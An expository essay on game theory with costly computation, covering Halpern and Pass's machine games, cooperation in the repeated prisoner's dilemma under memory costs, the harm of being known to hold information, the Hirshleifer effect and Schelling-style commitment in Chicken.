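In a standard game, a strategy that is best on average is also best for every type with positive probability. Otherwise the player could improve it by changing only what it does for one type. In a machine game, such a change may require much more computation, because the program first has to recognise the type.

Halpern and Pass show this with the primality bet on numbers of about 100 binary digits, where a right answer pays 2 and passing pays 1. Programs that take less than two units of time are free, and all others cost 2. Printing a fixed answer takes one unit, but testing the number takes more than two, so testing earns at most 2 − 2 = 0. Always guessing "not prime" loses money on average, so the best program always passes. If the number happens to be prime, a program that prints "prime" without reading its input would earn 2, but the player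 doesn't know to pick it.

A player may also want to change programs partway through a calculation. In another example from Halpern and Pass, the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and there are two programs:

| | Payoff on input 0 | Payoff on input 1 | Cost on either input | Average after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple program** | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| **Larger program** | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 2.75 |

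The simple program is better at the start. But once it has read a 0, the player would prefer to switch to the larger program and get 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 instead of 2.

In a sequential equilibrium, a player's program has to remain the best choice at every stage. Halpern and Pass define two versions. In the *ex ante* version, players commit to a program at the start and consider only changes that leave its cost on other inputs the same, so the simple program qualifies. In the *interim* version, players can reconsider along the way without that restriction, and the simple program doesn't qualify. The two versions agree if the cost of a run depends only on what happens during that run, as running time does. If the set of programs is finite, every game with a Nash equilibrium also has an *ex ante* sequential equilibrium with the same outcomes.

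### When telling the whole truth costs too much

Economists who design auctions and other rules for collective decisions rely on the revelation principle. Roughly, if players can reach an outcome in equilibrium with a trusted mediator's help, they can also reach it by truthfully telling a suitable mediator everything they know and following its advice. A designer can therefore consider only rules under which people report truthfully.

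The revelation principle fails if reporting information lowers a player's payoff, as Conitzer and Sandholm also pointed out. In an example from Halpern and Pass, two players each receive a string of, say, 1,000 bits. The strings are either identical or agree in at most 10 places. Each player gets 1 for correctly saying whether the strings are identical, but only if they have sent fewer than 12 bits. Different strings can't match in all their first 11 places, so both players can send their first 11 bits to a mediator, who compares them and announces the answer. This is an equilibrium, but reporting the full string never is, because a player who sends 1,000 bits gets 0 whatever the mediator does with them.

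### What players are assumed to know

The model assumes that players know the cost of running every program and, as in the one-player theory, can compare programs at no cost. Halpern and Pass think this is appropriate for players with plenty of experience of the game. The model also assumes that players have every program available from the start, whereas a chess player has to come up with interesting lines of play before comparing them. Halpern and Pass suggest starting players with a few programs they understand well and making "think more" one of their options. Thinking might give a player new programs or better estimates of the old ones, and the player could stop and act at any time.

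Players also choose their programs without seeing the ones their opponents have chosen. If the opponents' programs stay fixed, giving a player another program to choose from, even a cleverer one, can't lower the maximum of U, because the player can ignore it. A computation can have a negative strategic effect only if other players act differently, either because the equilibrium changes or because they can observe what the player runs or knows.

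A new program can change the equilibrium even if players can't see which program the others choose. Suppose a client can send a sealed bid through a broker. If the broker delivers it unread, each gets 3. If the client stays away, each gets 1. Now suppose the broker gains access to a program that can break the seal. Running it would give the broker 5 after computing costs and the client −1, so the broker would run it on any bid the client sent. A client who knows the program is available therefore stays away, and the broker's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

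New equilibria can also appear in infinitely repeated games when each player knows that the other's computing power is restricted, as *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* shows. A strategy that would do badly against an unlimited opponent may be safe against a limited one. If players can observe each other's programs, a different model is needed, such as "program equilibrium", in which each program receives the other's code as input. Fortnow and Santhanam contrast that model with their own approach.

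### Can costs explain anything?

In any standard game, any strategies that programs can carry out become an equilibrium if running any other program lowers a player's utility enough. Each player would then stick to their strategy whatever the others did. Since the theory can explain every possible behaviour this way, it seems to predict nothing.

Halpern and Pass raise this objection themselves. They reply that the model reflects real behaviour, since people do keep using strategies they know are not the best because switching takes effort. They also say that the restrictions on behaviour are meant to come from specific, plausible costs, such as those of using memory or randomising, and not from the general framework.

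The first reply shows that switching costs exist, but it doesn't stop a theorist from choosing the costs after seeing the behaviour. The second is stronger if someone can check the costs independently. If people play rock-paper-scissors unevenly because randomising is hard, giving them a die should make their play more even. Halpern and Pass propose a similar test for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players would see how many rounds remain. A change in their play would suggest that keeping track of the rounds had been costly.

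## How free memory can destroy cooperation in a repeated game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Halpern and Pass use these payoffs, with the first player's given first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and −3 instead of −5 if the other player defects. Both players therefore defect and get −3 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

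Repeating the game might allow cooperation, because a player can punish a defection in a later round. But suppose both players know that there will be exactly N rounds. Both defect in round N, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Nothing they do in round N − 1 can then change what happens in round N, so they defect in round N − 1 too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. If computation is free, both players defect in every round of every Nash equilibrium.

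People often cooperate anyway, sometimes for the whole game, and Halpern and Pass find it hard to call them irrational when they do so much better than players who follow the theory. A simple strategy called tit for tat has also done very well in tournaments between computer programs. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, so two players who use it cooperate throughout.

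### A charge for counting

The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. This requires the player to count rounds. Halpern and Pass therefore turn the repeated game into a machine game and charge for memory. Each program receives the opponent's previous move as input, so tit for tat needs no memory. A program that counts rounds does need memory, so its player incurs the charge.

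A payoff in round m is multiplied by d^m, where d is a discount factor between 0.5 and 1, so later payoffs count for less. If the game has N rounds, with N greater than two, and the charge for memory is at least 2d^N, then both players using tit for tat is an equilibrium.

To prove this, we first consider a player who switches to a program with memory. Defecting only in the last round gains 2d^N, which is no more than the charge. Defecting earlier is worse, because a first defection in round k gains 2d^k, but the opponent's retaliation in the next round reduces the player's payoff by at least 6d^(k+1), which is more.

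A program without memory avoids the charge but can't tell the last round from the ones before it. If it sometimes defects after seeing the opponent cooperate, its first defection is at least as likely to come in round N − 1 as in round N. In round N it would gain 2d^N, and in round N − 1 it would lose at least 6d^N − 2d^(N−1). If the two are equally likely, they add up to 2d^(N−1) − 4d^N, which is negative whenever d is above 0.5. (The proof needs more than two rounds because in a two-round game a program can pick out the last round without counting. It cooperates when it has not yet seen a move and defects when it has.)

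With d = 0.9 and N = 50, a charge of 2 × 0.9^50, or about 0.01, is enough to sustain cooperation. Each player's discounted total is about 26.9 if both cooperate throughout and −26.9 if both always defect. Shorter games need a higher charge because the last round is discounted less. For example, a charge of 0.1 is enough only if the game has at least 29 rounds.

The threshold is this low mainly because of discounting. Without discounting, defecting in the last round gains 2 regardless of the game's length, so the charge has to be at least 2. That is still small compared with the 150 each player would earn by cooperating for 50 rounds.

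### Who gains from free memory

A charge for memory does not guarantee cooperation, because constant defection is still an equilibrium. It needs no memory, and nobody gains by cooperating with a player who always defects. But when memory is free, constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome. Players who had been cooperating and then adjust to the new equilibrium each lose about 53.7, although the opportunity that undermines their cooperation is worth only 0.01.

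The outcome is different if only one player has free memory. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008), and later Halpern and Pass, describe an equilibrium in which the player without free memory uses tit for tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. In that round, the defector gets 5 instead of 3, and the other player gets −5 instead of 3. After discounting, the defector gains about 0.01 and the other player loses about 0.04, so both still finish with more than 26.8.

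The player charged for memory can foresee the other player's defection in the last round but would have to count rounds to prepare for it. The best preparation is to defect in the last two rounds, which gains 2 × 0.9^49 + 2 × 0.9^50, or about 0.022. The charge must be at least that large for this equilibrium to hold, about twice the minimum needed when both players are charged.

Now suppose the second player's memory also becomes free, and both players know it. The only equilibrium outcome is again constant defection, and the second player's total falls from 26.8 to −26.9. This negative strategic effect depends on the opponent knowing about the change. If the second player's memory became free in secret, the opponent would go on cooperating until the last round, and the second player could collect the extra 0.022. The second player benefits from being known to find counting costly, much as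 a driver in Chicken benefits from throwing out the steering wheel.

### Automata that are too small to count

Some earlier models with finite automata limit memory instead of lowering a player's payoff for using it. Each state of an automaton specifies whether to cooperate or defect, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. Tit for tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

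An automaton that cooperates with tit for tat for N − 1 rounds and then defects needs N states. Its opponent makes the same move every round, so the automaton can count rounds only by changing state. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if both players' automata have at least two states but fewer than N. In a game of 50 rounds, a player whose automaton has 50 states can take advantage of tit for tat by defecting in the last round.

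Neyman's result, in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), also covers automata large enough to count the rounds. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, for any whole number k and a long enough game (how long depends on k), there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/k per round if both automata have between N^(1/k) and N^k states. With k = 10, for example, players can average more than 2.9 even if their automata have as many as N^10 states.

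Since these automata have enough memory to count rounds, the equilibrium has to use up that memory. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls the method a "password to heaven". The players begin with a prescribed string of moves, and following it takes up so much of each automaton's memory that it can no longer identify the point near the end where defecting would raise its payoff.

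Halpern and Pass doubt that this explains why people cooperate, because the strategies are complex and require large automata. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly objects that cooperation usually comes from "exhausting" the machine. Tit for tat with a penalty for counting is a more natural description of what people might be doing.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved in 1994 that if both players' automata have at least 2^(N−1) states in an N-round game, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. For 50 rounds, that is about 563 trillion states. A later chapter, Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, shows that only one player's automaton has to be limited for cooperation to survive. In long games, near-complete cooperation remains possible as long as the smaller automaton grows with the number of rounds but more slowly than exponentially. The other can be any size.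 This resembles the case in which using memory lowers only one player's payoff.

### When the charge falls on punishment

Penalizing automata for having more states can also make cooperation harder. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studied a game that never ends, so there is no last round to count towards. Players care first about their average payoff, and if two automata give the same average, they choose the one with fewer states.

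Two players using tit for tat would cooperate forever and never enter the state in which they defect. Either player would prefer to delete that state, because the smaller automaton would earn just as much, so tit for tat is not an equilibrium here. The automaton that remains always cooperates, which the other player can exploit.

The two models treat tit for tat differently because they count memory differently. Rubinstein's automaton needs a state to remember the opponent's last move, whereas Halpern and Pass's program receives that move as an input. Their result depends on this choice. If tit for tat cost even slightly more than a program that always cooperates, a player facing tit for tat would switch to always cooperating, and the cooperative equilibrium would fail in the finite game too. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this indirectly by allowing additional computation costs only if programs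 as simple as tit for tat are exempt.

Players who prefer automata with fewer states can still cooperate if their automata start in the state used for punishment. Abreu and Rubinstein (1988) analysed the equilibria of such games in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. In one equilibrium, both automata begin in a state that Rubinstein calls "Showoff". Each defects in the first round and, if the other did too, cooperates from then on. If either defects later, the other goes back to Showoff. Neither player benefits from deleting Showoff, because an automaton that never defects never gets the other to cooperate.

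Rubinstein's 1986 paper ruled out this equilibrium by requiring each automaton to remain the best choice throughout the game. Once the players have shown that they can punish, each would prefer to drop the punishment state. The remaining equilibria are constant defection and cycles in which the players take turns exploiting each other. With Halpern and Pass's payoffs, strict alternation gives each player an average of 0.

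In these models the number of states only breaks ties. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* instead subtracts a charge for each state from the average payoff per round. With Halpern and Pass's payoffs, two Showoff automata each earn 3 per round, minus the charge for two states. A player who switches to constant defection saves the charge for one state but gets −3 and 5 in alternate rounds, an average of 1. Cooperation therefore survives as long as the charge is at most 2 per state. Above 6, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and the paper conjectures that for payoffs like these the same is true of any charge above 2.

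Even in a finitely repeated game, the effect depends on what is penalised. In *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, Ho simulated a population of automata that evolved by a process modelled on natural selection. The automata defected often at first but came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when Ho penalised automata for their size, but not when he penalised them for how often they switched states. This makes sense for tit for tat, since two such automata never change state while they cooperate, whereas an automaton that counts rounds has to change state every round. A switching penalty is therefore closer to Halpern and Pass's penalty, which applies to counting but not to the ability to retaliate.

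*Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) shows that when memory is costly, letting players randomise over automata restores all the equilibrium payoffs an infinitely repeated game would have without limits on computation, including the payoff from full cooperation.

### Looking for the cost of counting

Halpern and Pass propose a test in which a counter would show players the round number, as lap counters do for competitive swimmers. If the effort of counting rounds sustains cooperation, players who see the counter should cooperate less.

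Their model also suggests a more specific test. If only one player has a counter, and both know it, cooperation can continue until that player defects in the last round, but if both have counters, it should unravel completely. However, a counter that both can see also makes each player surer that the other knows when the game will end, which can matter even when memory is free. Experimenters once gave one player the true number of rounds and the other a number five too low, without telling them which was which. Cooperation until the second-last round was then an equilibrium outcome, and many players did cooperate beyond the number of rounds they had been given. A good test would therefore have to vary the difficulty of counting without changing what players know about each other.

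Results from ordinary repeated games don't settle the question. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that after more than half a century of experiments, the evidence on whether people cooperate less as they gain experience was inconclusive. They also found that the game's parameters significantly affect initial cooperation, which backward induction does not predict. Halpern and Pass's model allows for such effects, since the charge needed to sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs and the number of rounds, but many other explanations might too.

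In the nearest thing to a direct test, experimenters made remembering harder instead of easier. People played a finitely repeated multiplayer prisoner's dilemma while keeping a number in mind. Those who had to remember two digits defected more near the end than those who had to remember seven, as one would expect if planning a late defection takes memory. They were also better at adjusting their play to earlier rounds, so responding to earlier moves seems to take mental effort too, although Halpern and Pass treat it as free in tit for tat. Remembering seven digits may also leave less attention for working out that a late defection raises one's payoff, so the experiment can't show whether people defected less because it was harder to count rounds or because it was harder to reason about them.

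## When being known to know more lowers a player's payoff

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, free memory harms a player only if the opponent knows about it. The same effect occurs in a card game with a single round. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 announces a guess at its colour, and player 2 hears it before announcing a guess. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, right or wrong. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

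Economists usually credit the game to *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990), which studies an informed outsider who influences a game by choosing what to tell the players. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) instead credits it to *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003).

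If neither player has seen the card, player 2 can repeat player 1's guess and get 2, or contradict it and have an even chance of 6. Contradicting is better, so each player expects 3.

Now suppose player 1 has seen the card and player 2 knows this. Player 1 gains nothing by lying. If player 2 repeats the guess, player 1 gets 2 either way, and if player 2 contradicts it, player 1 gets 6 for telling the truth and nothing for lying. Player 2 therefore trusts the guess and repeats it, so each gets 2. (Player 1 could lie up to a third of the time without changing player 2's reply, but each player gets 2 in every equilibrium.) If player 1 has looked in secret, player 2 still contradicts the guess, and player 1 gets 6.

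| Who knows the colour | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 3 | 3 |
| Player 1, and player 2 is aware of it | 2 | 2 |
| Player 1, in secret | 6 | 0 |
| Player 2 only | 1 | 4 |
| Both players | 2 | 2 |

Whether knowledge hurts player 1 depends on what player 2 knows and can do. If player 2 already knows the colour, learning it raises player 1's payoff from 1 to 2. If player 2 had to guess without hearing player 1, an informed player 1 would average 4, compared with at most 3 when neither knows the colour. This would hold even if player 2 knew that player 1 was informed.

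### Looking in secret

Player 1 can gain from looking even if player 2 suspects it, as long as the suspicion is weak enough. Suppose player 2 thinks there is a probability s that player 1 has looked, and that a player 1 who hasn't looked picks a colour at random. The guess is then wrong with probability (1 − s)/2, so contradicting it pays 3(1 − s) dollars on average. If s is below 1/3, this is more than the 2 dollars for repeating the guess, so player 2 contradicts it. A player 1 who has looked then gets 6 dollars, and one who hasn't gets 3 on average. If s is above 1/3, player 2 repeats the guess and player 1 gets 2 dollars whether or not they looked, so a player 1 who hasn't looked loses a dollar on average because player 2 suspects that they have.

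However strongly player 2 suspects that player 1 has looked, a player 1 who has looked does at least as well as one who hasn't. Player 2 can't tell which they are facing and so plays the same way against both, and the one who has looked can still guess at random. This is the reasoning behind Good's theorem, with player 2's strategy held fixed. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, proves more generally that extra information can't make a player worse off in equilibrium if one larger game contains both the situation in which the player has it and the situation in which they don't, and the other players' information is the same in both.

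Neyman concludes that the usual demonstration of harmful information is mistaken, because it compares the equilibria of two different games. Player 1's payoff does drop from 3 to 2 because player 2's beliefs change, and player 1's knowledge alone would not change them. But a player deciding whether to look at the card in full view is choosing between those two games, and so has good reason to compare them.

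### A colour that player 1 can compute

A calculation can replace the card. Let "red" mean that the billionth digit of pi is odd and "black" that it is even. Neither player knows the digit, and only player 1 has a computer that can work it out in time. If player 2 watches the calculation finish, the payoffs are the same as if player 1 had openly looked at a card, although player 1 has observed nothing new about the world.

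More often, player 2 knows only that player 1 could do the calculation. Suppose it costs c dollars, and player 2 contradicts the guess with probability d. Player 1 can then expect

- 2(1 − d) + 3d = 2 + d from guessing at random,
- 2(1 − d) + 6d − c = 2 + 4d − c from computing the digit and telling the truth.

These are equal when d = c/3. For any cost c between 0 and 3, in the equilibrium that treats the colours alike, player 2 contradicts the guess with probability c/3. Player 1 computes the digit a third of the time, which makes player 2 indifferent. Player 1's expected payoff is 2 + c/3.

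When the calculation costs 30 cents, player 1 expects 2.10, compared with 3 without the computer, despite not using it most of the time. Player 1 would do better with a slower machine that made the calculation more expensive. At a cost of 1.50, the expected payoff is 2.50. At 3 or more, the calculation is never worth doing, so player 1 gets 3 again.

*Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) finds a similar effect when a player can pay to see the opponent's move. In one of its games, the opponent has two risky moves and a safe one that gives both players 0. If the player can see the move for free, the best reply to either risky move leaves the opponent with −1, so the opponent plays safe. Both would do better if the player could not look. A low price can also deter the opponent from taking risks, although in most of the paper's games a lower price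 raises the buyer's payoff.

### Four premises

The argument that computing ability can hurt player 1 has four premises:

1. Player 1 can compute the digit cheaply enough for it to be worth doing.
2. Player 2 knows this, or thinks it likely enough.
3. Player 1 cannot credibly promise to leave the answer unused.
4. Player 2's best response therefore changes, and the change lowers player 1's payoff.

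Player 1 can attack the first premise by proving ignorance. This is harder than proving knowledge, because someone who knows the digit can prove it by naming it but can also behave exactly like someone who doesn't. Player 1 can more easily prove that it lacks the means to find the digit, for example by handing over the computer before anyone chooses which digit to use.

The second premise no longer holds if player 1 computes the digit in secret. This gives player 1 the highest payoff, but at player 2's expense, and it stops working once player 2 assigns a probability above 1/3 to player 1 having computed the digit. If people in player 1's position often compute it in secret, those in player 2's position have reason to become suspicious, and then people in player 1's position who never computed it lose too.

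Player 1 can remove the third premise by making a commitment, even after learning the digit. The fourth premise depends on the payoffs and the order of moves, so player 1 can usually avoid it only by playing a different game.

### Learning the answer and ignoring it

A lone decision-maker can always ignore unwanted information. It seems that player 1 could also compute the digit, ignore it and guess by coin toss.

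Suppose player 1 promises to guess by flipping a coin, and player 2 believes it. Player 2 then contradicts the guess, since a coin is right only half the time. But if player 2 will contradict the guess, player 1 can get 6 by naming the true colour, instead of an average of 3 by following the coin. Player 1 therefore has a reason to break the promise if player 2 believes it. Player 2 can foresee this, so the promise changes nothing and each player gets 2.

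A referee could solve the problem by tossing the coin in public and entering the result as player 1's guess. Player 2 would contradict it, and each would expect 3 even if player 1 knew the digit. Half the time, player 1 would know that the coin had landed on the wrong colour and would have to let player 2 take the 6 dollars. This works only if player 1 can't then change the guess and player 2 knows that. Without a referee or some other way to commit, player 1 does better not knowing the answer, because ignorance that player 2 can see can serve as the commitment.

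### Games in which information helps

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel note that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, more information can't hurt the player who receives it. A player's equilibrium payoff is the most they can guarantee themselves, whatever the opponent does. More information can't reduce that guarantee, because the player can still use the old strategy without having to commit to ignoring the information.

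In the card game, player 1 can guarantee an average of 2 dollars with or without knowing the colour. If player 1 doesn't know it, player 2 tries to win 6, which also happens to raise player 1's average to 3. If player 2 knows that player 1 knows the colour, player 2 has no reason to try, and player 1 loses the extra dollar.

A player who considers only guaranteed payoffs can lose by learning something true, even when the opponent's behaviour stays the same. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) gives an example in which a cautious player chooses between left, which guarantees 0, and right, which guarantees 1 and would actually yield 3. The opponent truthfully reveals which move it would make on the left, which raises the guarantee there to 2. The cautious player switches to the left and gets 2 instead of 3, while the opponent gets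 3 instead of 2. If each player makes n binary decisions, the opponent needs at most n such disclosures to bring about any outcome that disclosures can achieve. An expected-utility maximiser would be harder to steer because it would also consider what the opponent would probably do on the right.

Bassan and colleagues identify games in which information helps everyone. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other achievable outcome gives one player more without giving another less. They prove that if the better-informed players have only one Pareto-optimal combination of payoffs, that combination is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. For example, if both players in the card game got 6 when both were right and nothing otherwise, knowing the colour would let them collect 6 each. Players with more information could still settle on a worse equilibrium.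 The original card game fails the condition because one outcome gives 6 to player 1, another gives 6 to player 2, and both are Pareto optimal.

They also prove a partial converse. If no single combination in a set of achievable payoffs is best for everyone, then in some game with those payoffs, a player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. This is consistent with the result for zero-sum games, since the player may prefer that equilibrium because the opponent knows less.

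A well-informed player can also earn less than a badly informed rival and still benefit from the information. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, describe two players who decide whether to invest in a project of uncertain value. A player who invests gets the project's value if the other also invests, and the value minus 1 if the other does not. Staying out pays 0. Let the value be −1, 0.8 or 2 with equal probability. One player knows the value. The other receives a signal that is bad when the value is −1, good when it is 2, and equally likely to be bad or good when it is 0.8.

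In the only equilibrium, the informed player invests unless the value is −1, and the rival invests only after a good signal. The two players earn the same as each other when the value is −1 or 2. When it is 0.8, the informed player averages 0.3 and the rival averages 0.4. The informed player does worse because they don't know the rival's signal, so they invest without knowing whether the rival will, while the rival invests only when the informed player is sure to invest too. But if the informed player knew nothing, their average over all three values would fall from about 0.77 to 0.1.

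### News that destroys insurance

Information can also do harm when everyone receives it and nobody has to outguess anyone. For example, the two traders would rather split 1,000 dollars than let a digit of pi decide who gets it all. If each values a sum of money at its square root, an equal split is worth √500, or about 22.4, to each of them. The gamble is worth half of √1,000, or about 15.8, the same as a sure 250 dollars. If someone announces the digit before they have agreed to split, the lucky trader refuses. Before anyone knows the digit, the prospect of this announcement makes each trader worse off by the equivalent of 250 dollars, although the total is still 1,000.

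A trader who secretly computed the digit could split the money when the digit was unfavourable and refuse when it was favourable, and so get either 500 or 1,000. If the other trader knew about the calculation, they would take an offer to split as a sign that the digit favoured them and turn it down, so both traders would be left with the gamble.

Economists call the loss of insurance through public news the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). Hirshleifer asked how much a community should pay for everyone to learn in advance which future would occur, and his answer, as quoted in the blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009), was "NONE". According to Hatchondo's *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (2005), Drèze had already noticed that information could have negative value, and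 Hirshleifer formalised the argument.

The result depends on when people can trade. Hatchondo quotes Marshall's conclusion that news is harmless but worthless if people have already insured against it. If the news arrives before they can insure, they would pay to suppress or delay it. Schlee studied the case where news arrives first and found that better public information typically makes everyone worse off if the economy's total wealth is certain, if some people are indifferent to risk, or if the economy behaves as though it had a single representative member.

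The news must also be useless for anything except trading. Hirshleifer gave an example in which people can use the news to invest better, and the gain outweighs the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* describes a similar trade-off when people have no insurance contracts. Public information helps them protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder to share risk through the market. Hatchondo adds that when people hold different private information, their disagreements can discourage them from sharing risk. More precise information reduces those disagreements, so it can leave people better insured.

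Hatchondo mentions two cases that fit the theory. In a survey of families with a hereditary risk of breast and ovarian cancer, 57% of those interviewed declined a free genetic test, some citing fear of losing health insurance. In January and April 2001, the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates between its scheduled meetings. Banerjee and Seccia found unusually heavy trading in interest-rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings, but not before these two cuts. If some of that trading is normally insurance, the surprise cuts left people no time to buy it. Neither case shows how large the harm is, since people may refuse a test or trade futures for other reasons.

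A seller can profit from harmful information by giving some of it away. In *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026), a seller can expect to earn at most 1/4 in total from selling two investors information about which firm will succeed. The seller can earn more by first giving them part of the information for free, because this lowers their expected payoff without the rest and so raises the price they will pay for it.

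### Choosing harmful information

Jamison and Karlan (2005), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, tested whether people avoid information that lowers their profits. They recruited 246 students in Durban, South Africa, to bid in pairs in sealed auctions. The higher bidder won and kept the difference between the item's value to them and their bid. If both bidders value an item at 50 and each knows this, either would outbid any offer below 50, so in equilibrium both bid 50 and earn nothing. Bidders who don't know each other's values can bid below their own value and make a profit.

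In some pairs, both students knew both values, and in others, each student knew only their own. In the first eight rounds, the students who knew only their own value bid 2.93 rand less on average and earned 1.18 rand more per round, about 15 US cents at the time. Jamison and Karlan then explained both sets of rules and asked the students which they wanted for the next eight rounds. Of the 246 students, 116 (47%) chose to have both players know both values.

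The students had experienced only one set of rules when they chose, and they tended to prefer the one they had started with. Jamison and Karlan suggest that some people dislike unknown odds so much that they will accept lower profits to avoid them, and found some support for this in a separate survey. They also consider a simpler explanation, that knowing both values saves the effort of working out what to bid.

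In the second eight rounds, students without the extra information no longer earned more. Jamison and Karlan think those who had seen both values remembered how close the two usually were, and kept bidding high even when they could no longer see the opponent's value. Students who had started without the information earned more in these rounds under either set of rules.

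## Refusing to work out the other driver's move in Chicken

In the card game, player 1 loses a dollar because player 2 knows that player 1 has seen the card. A driver in Chicken who can work out the other driver's move loses in the same way if the other driver knows about this ability. Such a driver can therefore do better by giving up the ability.

The economist Thomas Schelling collected many cases in which people gain from being unable to do something. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he observes that a parent's threat to punish a child for crying has no effect if the child is crying too loudly to hear it. When a couple argue by telephone about where to meet for dinner, the wife can win by announcing where she is going and hanging up, which leaves her husband to join her or eat alone. Foreign troops may have done well against local uprisings partly because they didn't speak the language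 and so couldn't understand the crowd's threats and promises. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling notes that the threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an opponent who isn't intelligent enough to understand it.

A driver who throws out the steering wheel still hears and understands everything, but can no longer act on it. Nobody gains by threatening this driver, just as nobody gains by threatening the crying child. Schelling notes that ignorance helps a player only if the opponent recognises it and takes it into account.

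### What a forecast does to the forecaster

The payoffs from Chicken show how much a driver can lose by being able to forecast the other's move. As before, a driver gets 5 for going straight while the other swerves, 1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 3 if both swerve and −5 in a crash. Suppose that a driver who can forecast always makes the best response to the other's move, and that both drivers know who can forecast.

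| Who can forecast the other's move | First driver gets | Second driver gets |
|---|---|---|
| First driver only | 1 | 5 |
| Neither driver | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second driver only | 5 | 1 |

A driver who alone can forecast gets 1 because the other goes straight, and 2.5 is the payoff from the mixed equilibrium. (If both can forecast, each forecast depends on the other, and the payoffs alone don't settle who swerves.)

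So if the second driver can't forecast, the first gains 1.5 by giving up the ability to forecast. To get the full 5, the first driver needs an opponent who can predict, or at least see, that the first will go straight. Otherwise, the first driver's decision to go straight can't make the other swerve.

In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams examined all 78 structurally different games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In six of them, including Chicken, an all-knowing player does worse than the opponent, as long as the opponent is aware of the omniscience. Brams also looked for rules that would remove this disadvantage, such as letting both players move again after their first choices. That rule may suit a dispute between governments, but drivers can't move again after they crash.

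The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* presents the same reasoning. A commenter objected that a game in which the predictor prefers to give way must be Chicken, not a prisoner's dilemma.

Forecasts don't have to be perfect to do harm. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, model a predictor who is right with probability p and always acts on the prediction, facing an opponent who knows p. With the Chicken payoffs, the opponent can expect

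- 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5 from going straight,
- p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p from swerving.

The opponent does better by going straight if p, the chance that the prediction is right, is above 2/3. A predictor who is right 90% of the time faces an opponent who always goes straight, and averages only 0.4 because one prediction in ten ends in a crash. A predictor who is right 60% of the time averages 4.2, because the opponent can't rely on the predictor being right and so swerves. These figures assume the predictor always acts on the prediction. The 90% predictor would do better by always swerving, but would still get only 1.

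Predicting well is a handicap in Chicken because of the game's structure, but it isn't one in general. Brams and Kilgour find eight other games in which a good enough predictor leads to an outcome that both players prefer to the equilibrium.

### Four conditions

The limit helps a driver only if the other driver knows about it. Suppose one driver throws out the steering wheel without the other noticing, and the other still swerves with probability 3/4. The first driver's expected payoff is 5 × 3/4 − 5 × 1/4 = 2.5, the same as before. But the chance of a crash rises from 1/16 to 1/4, and the other driver's expected payoff falls from 2.5 to −0.5.

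The limit also has to be permanent. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes a binding bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 for it or forfeit $5,000. The buyer would now lose by paying more than $16,000, so the seller must accept that price or keep the house unless the bet is cancelled. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, and the third party has a reason to accept because the bet pays nothing if the house sells for $16,000. A blindfold in Chicken has the same weakness if the driver can lift it. The other driver can go straight and sound the horn, which gives the blindfolded driver a strong reason to look.

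Even a visible and permanent limit is useless if the other side can't get out of the way. In 1957, striking railway workers in Japan sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations. Schelling suggests that an engineer could set the train moving slowly, climb down in full view, walk through the station and get back on when the train caught up. The strikers can count on the train stopping while the engineer is in the cab, but they have to move once it is empty. If they have packed themselves in too tightly to clear the track in time, the engineer has only given up the ability to stop the train before it hits them.

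The strikers can also commit first, by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key. This works if the engineer learns of it while still in the cab. If the engineer has already jumped, both sides are committed and neither can avoid the collision. So the tactic also requires that the other side hasn't already committed. A driver who closes their eyes after the other has thrown out the steering wheel gets −5 instead of 1. In Schelling's version, being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help if the sender is already committed to the threat.

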